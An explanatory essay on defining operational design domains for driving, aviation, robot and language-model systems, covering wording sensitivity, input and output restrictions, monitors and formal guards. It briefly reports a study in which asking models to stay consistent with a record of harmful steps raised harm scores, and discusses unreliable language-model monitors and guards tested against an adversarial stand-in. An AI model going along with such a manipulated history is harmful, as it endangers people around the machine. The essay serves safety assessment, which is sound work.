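For road vehicles, the standard ISO 34503 supplies the vocabulary. ISO (2023) sorts conditions into scenery (such as roads and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the car itself). An ODD for a motorway driving function might include these entries:

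| Attribute | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Drivable area type | Motorway | All other roads |
| Temporary structures | None | Roadworks |
| Rainfall | Up to 0.77 cm per hour | Heavier rain |
| Snowfall | None | Any |
| Illumination | Daylight | Dusk and night |
| Traffic agents | Cars, lorries, motorcycles | Pedestrians, cyclists |
| Subject vehicle | Up to 110 km/h | Faster |

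The rain limit comes from Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, whose valet parking system uses the border between moderate and heavy rain. They find the attributes by working backwards from hazards. For example, a car may hit a pedestrian that its detector missed, and the detector may miss people in rain, fog or poor light, so each of these conditions needs a limit.

Engineers can then count the conditions they have covered. Suppose they divide the motorway ODD into four levels of rain, three of traffic density, four of speed, three of road curvature, three heights of the sun and two road surfaces. That makes 864 combinations. By the rule of three, 300 tests of each combination without a failure would put its failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. This takes 259,200 tests in total, which is feasible in simulation. ISO requires developers to compare their test scenarios with the ODD, and also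 calls for tests outside it to make sure that nobody can misuse the system there.

People sometimes walk along a motorway after a breakdown, even if the car's operational design domain (ODD) excludes pedestrians. ISO therefore distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, the real conditions in which the car will drive, and concedes that no practical ODD covers all of them. The car needs a fallback manoeuvre for when it leaves its ODD, such as stopping on the hard shoulder. The ISO standard doesn't set requirements for the monitoring that would trigger the manoeuvre.

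### An ODD for a learned component

A network inside a vehicle receives sensor readings, not entries like "motorway", so it needs its own, more detailed ODD. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center start from the conditions for the whole aircraft and derive a separate ODD for each of the simplified collision-avoidance networks that Safety Nets correct. The aircraft may fly anywhere between 10,000 and 66,000 feet, for example, but the network that gives vertical advice needs only the height difference between two aircraft. If each climbs or descends at up to 5,000 feet per minute, they can close 10,000 feet within the network's 60-second look-ahead time, so the difference ranges from −10,000 to 10,000 feet.

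Their ODD for horizontal advice has 16 attributes by their count, against six in an earlier ODD for the same task. One addition is the type of aircraft, without which developers had no reason to leave helicopters out of the training data. Another is how sharply the aircraft can turn, because the best advice depends on it. There is also a column for the distribution of each attribute's values, though most of it stays blank until developers have collected the data.

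The ODD lists the pilot's reaction time and the GPS error as zero, so every real flight lies outside it. But listing these assumptions is useful, because anyone can see them, object to them and ask for wider ranges.

Werner and colleagues assume that any attribute not on the list has no effect on the system, and say that developers must check this. The assumption is reasonable for a network that reads a handful of numbers. They also admit that their table can't express conditions that depend on one another or change over time, though ISO's own format allows conditional entries.

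### Where a generative model strains the argument

With free text, no attribute can safely be left off the list, because any word might matter. If passengers can phrase an instruction to the motorway car in 1,000 ways, the 864 combinations become 864,000 and the number of tests rises to about 259 million. Those tests would still cover only the phrasings that the testers thought of.

A long history makes this worse, because earlier text can change how a model responds to the latest request. *History Anchors* (2026) gave language models 100 scenarios, each with a record of three harmful steps already taken. Under a plain prompt, four leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI never chose an unsafe action. When the experimenters added a sentence asking the models to stay consistent with that record, the average harm score rose by about 16 points on a scale from −10 to 10. A tester who checked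 the harmful history under the plain prompt would have found no problem. An ODD can exclude a known combination like this one, but nobody can list all the others.

Open-ended outputs make it hard to tell whether a model has passed a test. Engineers can compare collision-avoidance advice with a table of correct answers, but if a technician asks a language model how to clear a jammed conveyor, many different answers are acceptable and many others are dangerous. A person or another model therefore has to judge each reply, and both make mistakes.

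Mapping the training data to operating conditions is also difficult. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1, a driving model, on 80,000 hours of driving. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) points out that NVIDIA published the weights but neither the data nor the training recipe. Outsiders therefore can't check how much of the driving took place in heavy rain, though NVIDIA presumably can. For a general language model, this mapping makes little sense even for the developer, because most web pages can't be classified by conditions such as rain or traffic.

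Developers may not need such broad data for driving. KE:SAI released a camera-only driving model with 68 million weights, along with its full training recipe. The model trains in under a day on one eight-processor machine, and it beat Alpamayo 1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, in the AlpaSim simulator. This suggests that a carmaker could choose a model whose data an assessor can inspect, though a simulator result doesn't show that the small model is safer on a road.

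### Sensitivity to wording

Deterministic inference guarantees the same answer only for the same input, and a reworded question is a different input. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of rewording on 34 models with sampling off. A language model reworded each of almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six standard tests five times, and the 34 models answered all the versions. On average, a model gave at least two different answers to 15–30% of the questions, depending on the test.

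Some rewordings may have changed the meaning, since Lunardi and colleagues had not yet checked them thoroughly by hand. The models are also old, and the larger and more accurate ones were more consistent. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), three frontier models chose between two options in medical dilemmas. Rewording changed less than 9% of their decisions on average. This was statistically indistinguishable from the 3% that changed when the same text was run again with sampling on. That is reassuring about the models' judgement, but a safety case for a machine would need a far lower rate.

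Robots can be much more sensitive to wording than chatbots. Vision-language-action models take camera images and an instruction and produce movements. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) tested one of these models, π0.5, in simulation, using 50 arrangements of objects for each phrase. The model succeeded every time with "fire up the stove" and 6% of the time with "turn on the stove". In another test, it succeeded every time with "switch on the stove" and 2% of the time with "switch on the hot plate". These are extreme cases, because Watts and Cui were searching for large differences. But success rates differed by at least 18 percentage points in 44% of the pairs of phrases they compared on tasks the model had trained for.

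Training on varied wording helps a robot model follow reworded instructions. In *In-Context VLA* (2026), rewording the instructions lowered the success rate from 95.8% to 77.2% for a model trained on one fixed template, but only from 97.4% to 94.6% for one trained on varied phrasing.

A model can also seem steady because its output doesn't depend on the words. *Colosseum V2* (2026) found that rewording made almost no difference to a robot model called ACT, probably because ACT doesn't use language at all. Some driving models may behave similarly. *doPlan* (2026) tested 4,315 passenger instructions and found that the right instruction did not consistently bring a model's planned path closer to the one the car actually took.

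*ICR-Drive* (Hamid, Cui and Liang, 2026) tested two driving models in a simulator, changing only the instruction and keeping the route, weather, traffic and random seed the same. On short routes, rewording the instruction cut the driving score of one model, LMDrive, from 70.4 to 55.5. On full-length routes, rewording raised the score from 35.6 to 40.8, and typing errors raised it to 45.1. An engineer could not have predicted even the direction of the effect. Most of the drop on short routes came from the car not finishing them. The score for collisions and traffic violations hardly changed (0.935 before, 0.934 after), so the car mostly got lost instead of crashing.

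### A driving model and a factory assistant

Alpamayo, the best-known vision-language-action model for road vehicles, plans the car's path from camera images and writes out its reasoning. In October, Potter reported in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that six European projects were building on NVIDIA's hardware, which companies can combine with Alpamayo or their own software. None was yet a full commercial service.

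In its notes to the first published Alpamayo model, NVIDIA calls it a research tool, not a complete driving system, and warns that it lacks the redundant safety mechanisms a car needs. For products, the company offers Halos, which NVIDIA (2026) describes as a safety system of hardware, software, tools and models. In October it added Halos SAFE, an evaluation framework that combines simulation, tests of the real software and hardware, road tests and fleet monitoring, according to 界面's *英伟达推出自动驾驶安全评估框架，奔驰、沃尔沃等车企加速布局L3及L4自动驾驶* (2026). A conventional ODD argument uses the same elements.

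The evidence also has to concern the model that is deployed. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) explains that the model in the car has to fit the onboard computer and answer in time, and that larger models serve as a foundation for developing it. The smaller model needs its own tests, as does the compressed Llama on HC1.

In a factory, a language model might advise technicians or give orders to machines. Industrial Copilot, which Siemens and Microsoft announced in 2023, is an advisory assistant that gives maintenance staff repair instructions and drafts control programs for engineers. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3.1 would prohibit a company from letting Llama 3.1 8B, the model on the HC1 chip, direct its warehouse trucks. The policy bans uses that risk death or injury, including the operation of heavy machinery and transport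 technology. Meta has in effect given its model an operating domain, defined by what could go wrong rather than by what people type.

### Restricting the inputs

The warehouse company could replace the text box with 500 fixed commands. If the software clears the model's memory after every command, freezing and determinism are as useful as they are for the braking-force controller, because engineers can check the answer to every command. A stored table would again do the same job. If the model also keeps the previous nine commands in memory, there are about 10^27 possible sequences, which is too many to check.

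Watts and Cui tried a milder restriction that lets people use their own words. A language model studied which phrasings worked and wrote 10 to 20 rules, such as never replacing "plate" with "dish". A second model used these rules to rewrite each instruction before the robot started, while the robot's weights stayed frozen. On twelve new tasks, success rose by a relative 16–27%. For π0.5, success on tasks it had trained for rose from 93.6% to 97.8%. That makes the robot more useful, but one attempt in 45 still fails. General rules can't fix every flaw, since adding "purple" before "eggplant" raised success by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another.

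Designers can build a similar filter into the robot. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a planner breaks the request into steps, so that rephrasings never reach the part that moves the arm. *CoBoVLA* (2026) puts a set of discrete codes between the language part and the movement part. Its success rate falls from 91.4% to 81.1% when testers reword the instructions, while other models that start at 97–99% fall to between 46% and 76%. Engineers can test the movement part on every code, but they still have to show that the language part, whose input is as open as before, picks the right one.

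In a car, restricting the text solves only part of the problem. A carmaker can limit navigation instructions to "left", "right" and "straight on", which removes most of the problems with wording, but the cameras will still show whatever is on the road. Defining an operating domain for Alpamayo would then be roughly as hard as for any other camera network, though easier than for a chatbot.

### Restricting the outputs

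Restricting a model to a fixed set of outputs prevents nonsense, but the model can still choose the wrong output. For example, an allowed order to send a truck to bay 4 can be dangerous if somebody is repairing the floor there. *SecJev* (2026) tested models of four sizes that choose from set answers to security questions. When testers reworded 1,400 questions, the models kept the same answer for 95–98% of them, but between 15 and 38 answers, depending on the model, changed from right to wrong.

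If every item on the menu is harmless at all times, a wrong choice only wastes time, and the safety claim depends only on the menu. Otherwise, a conventional program has to check each choice against the situation, for example by reading a sensor in bay 4, and the claim then depends on the sensor and the program.

A planned path is easier to check than a sentence because it consists of positions and times. In 2020 Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff described a checker that works with any planner. It calculates everywhere that other road users could legally go in the next few seconds, and accepts a path only if the car avoids those places and has a safe manoeuvre available at the end. The guarantee holds however unreliable the planner is, but it requires the car to have detected the other road users correctly, which on a motorway again takes a neural network.

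At the CES trade fair in January 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a different arrangement, in which a simpler conventional driving program runs beside Alpamayo and an evaluator hands control to it when Alpamayo may not handle the situation. *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines* (Zurvas, 2026) lists the same pairing of Alpamayo with a Halos safety stack in the Mercedes project. The safety claim depends partly on the conventional program and partly on the evaluator. If the evaluator's confidence is too high in an unfamiliar scene, the conventional program never takes over.

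### Restricting the role to advice

Giving the model a purely advisory role puts a person between its output and any harm. Suppose a maintenance assistant gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 answers, and technicians notice 95% of these mistakes. At 200 questions a day, someone acts on bad advice about once every 100 days. If the technicians check less carefully after a year of mostly good answers and notice only half of the mistakes, this happens about once every ten days, even though the frozen model has not changed.

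The argument is stronger if technicians have a physical safeguard that doesn't depend on the assistant's advice. Before reaching into a machine, they can switch off its power and put a personal padlock on the switch. If the assistant's output wrongly indicates that the machine is safe, the padlock still prevents the machine from starting. The padlock doesn't help if the assistant recommends the wrong bolt for a guard and the guard comes loose a month later.

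An advisory role suits driving less well. A technician can put down the phone and check the manual, but a driver has only a second or two, and Tesla's recall showed how hard it is to keep drivers attentive. Giving a model an advisory role transfers the safety claim to a person, so the claim depends on whether that person has the time and independent information to check the advice.

### Watching for departure in service

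No instrument can detect that a sentence is outside a language model's operating domain the way a light meter can detect that a scene is too dark. Unusual vocabulary is a poor guide, because a sentence can be outside the domain and still use ordinary English such as "hot plate".

Designers could ask another language model whether each request lies within the domain. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tested whether models sort cases on either side of a boundary the same way when the neutral text around each case changes. A Claude Opus model changed its label for 33% of borderline cases and 5% of clear ones, and GPT-4o for 44% and 7%. Both were least consistent near the boundary, where a monitor most needs to be reliable. Other models were steadier on this test.

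The model's own probabilities offer a better warning. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed accents from French questions and introduced typing errors. One question asked for 30,000 divided by ten and then by ten again. Qwen3-14B answered correctly with a few accents missing and wrongly with more missing, but the probability of the right answer changed before the answer did. A system could refuse to act when its two most probable answers have similar probabilities, though it would still miss mistakes where the wrong answer is far more probable than any other. Yu and colleagues also found that the probabilities became less reliable as the errors in the text increased.

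A system could also put each request to the model in several wordings and stop if the answers differ. In Lunardi and colleagues' experiment, the more consistent large models were also more accurate, but the more consistent small models were less accurate, because some of the worst gave the same wrong answer every time. So agreement is useful evidence only once engineers have established that the model is good. The check also requires a vehicle to run the model several times for each decision.

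### Domains defined by task and consequence

The best case for giving a generative model a domain abandons the attempt to describe its inputs. Engineers describe the task and the harm to be prevented, then show that the harm can't happen whatever the model produces. For the warehouse truck, let *S* be the set of situations in which the truck can still stop before hitting anyone. A guard, *g*, takes the current situation *x* and the model's order *u*, and passes the order on or brakes instead. If *F* gives the situation a moment later, engineers have to show that

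*F*(*x*, *g*(*x*, *u*)) is in *S* for every *x* in *S* and every possible *u*.

If the truck starts the shift in *S*, it stays there all day. This holds for any order *u*, so the words that led to it, the length of the conversation and the model's training data don't matter. The ODD now covers floor grip, loads, speeds and how fast people walk, which is a short list of measurable quantities like Werner and colleagues' list for aircraft.

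On this approach, the company has to freeze the guard, but the model need not be frozen or deterministic. The company can retrain the model every week, or sample its answers at random, and the proof still holds. The approach also fits how such models are used. On 3 December, NVIDIA (2026) described how to use Alpamayo to guide robots, which have entirely different surroundings and hazards from cars. An operating domain that came with the weights would have been wrong for either the cars or the robots.

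The difficulty is defining *S*. A truck could block a fire exit by putting down one pallet at a time, even if no single pallet endangers anyone, so the definition has to require a clear exit. Engineers will miss some harms of this kind, as they miss entries in an ordinary ODD, though there are probably fewer harms in a warehouse than sentences in a language. The approach fails for advice because the consequences of a sentence depend on what the reader does with it.

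Relying on a guard also fails, at least in part, on a motorway, where braking isn't always safe. The guard would have to keep the car moving sensibly through traffic, which would make it a driving system itself. A carmaker could use a guard to prevent collisions with reliably detected objects. For everything else, the safety claim would depend on the model, and the carmaker would need evidence from tests across a conventional operational design domain (ODD).

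### An adversary in place of the model

Engineers could measure how much the safety claim depends on the model by replacing it with an adversary, a program that always picks the most dangerous output the guard will accept. They would keep the guard and run both versions of the system through the same simulated scenarios. If the warehouse truck still meets its safety target with the adversary, it doesn't need an ODD for language. If a car has one collision per million scenarios with Alpamayo and 1,000 with the adversary, the model accounts for a thousandfold reduction in risk, and the carmaker has to justify that reduction with evidence about the model.

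The remaining question is whether an ordinary list of conditions predicts how such a model behaves. The ride-hailing company Bolt has chosen Alpamayo and plans to collect driving data in Madrid from 2027 if regulators agree, with Germany among its next main markets, 界面 reported. Bolt could sort the Madrid results by the attributes in ISO 34503, publish the expected failure rate for each combination, and compare those rates with the same frozen model's failure rates in Germany under the same listed conditions. If the rates matched, the ODD would be adequate even though nobody outside NVIDIA can inspect the training data. If some rates were ten times as high in Germany, the list would be missing an attribute that matters, and the Madrid record would not be enough to approve the car for Germany.
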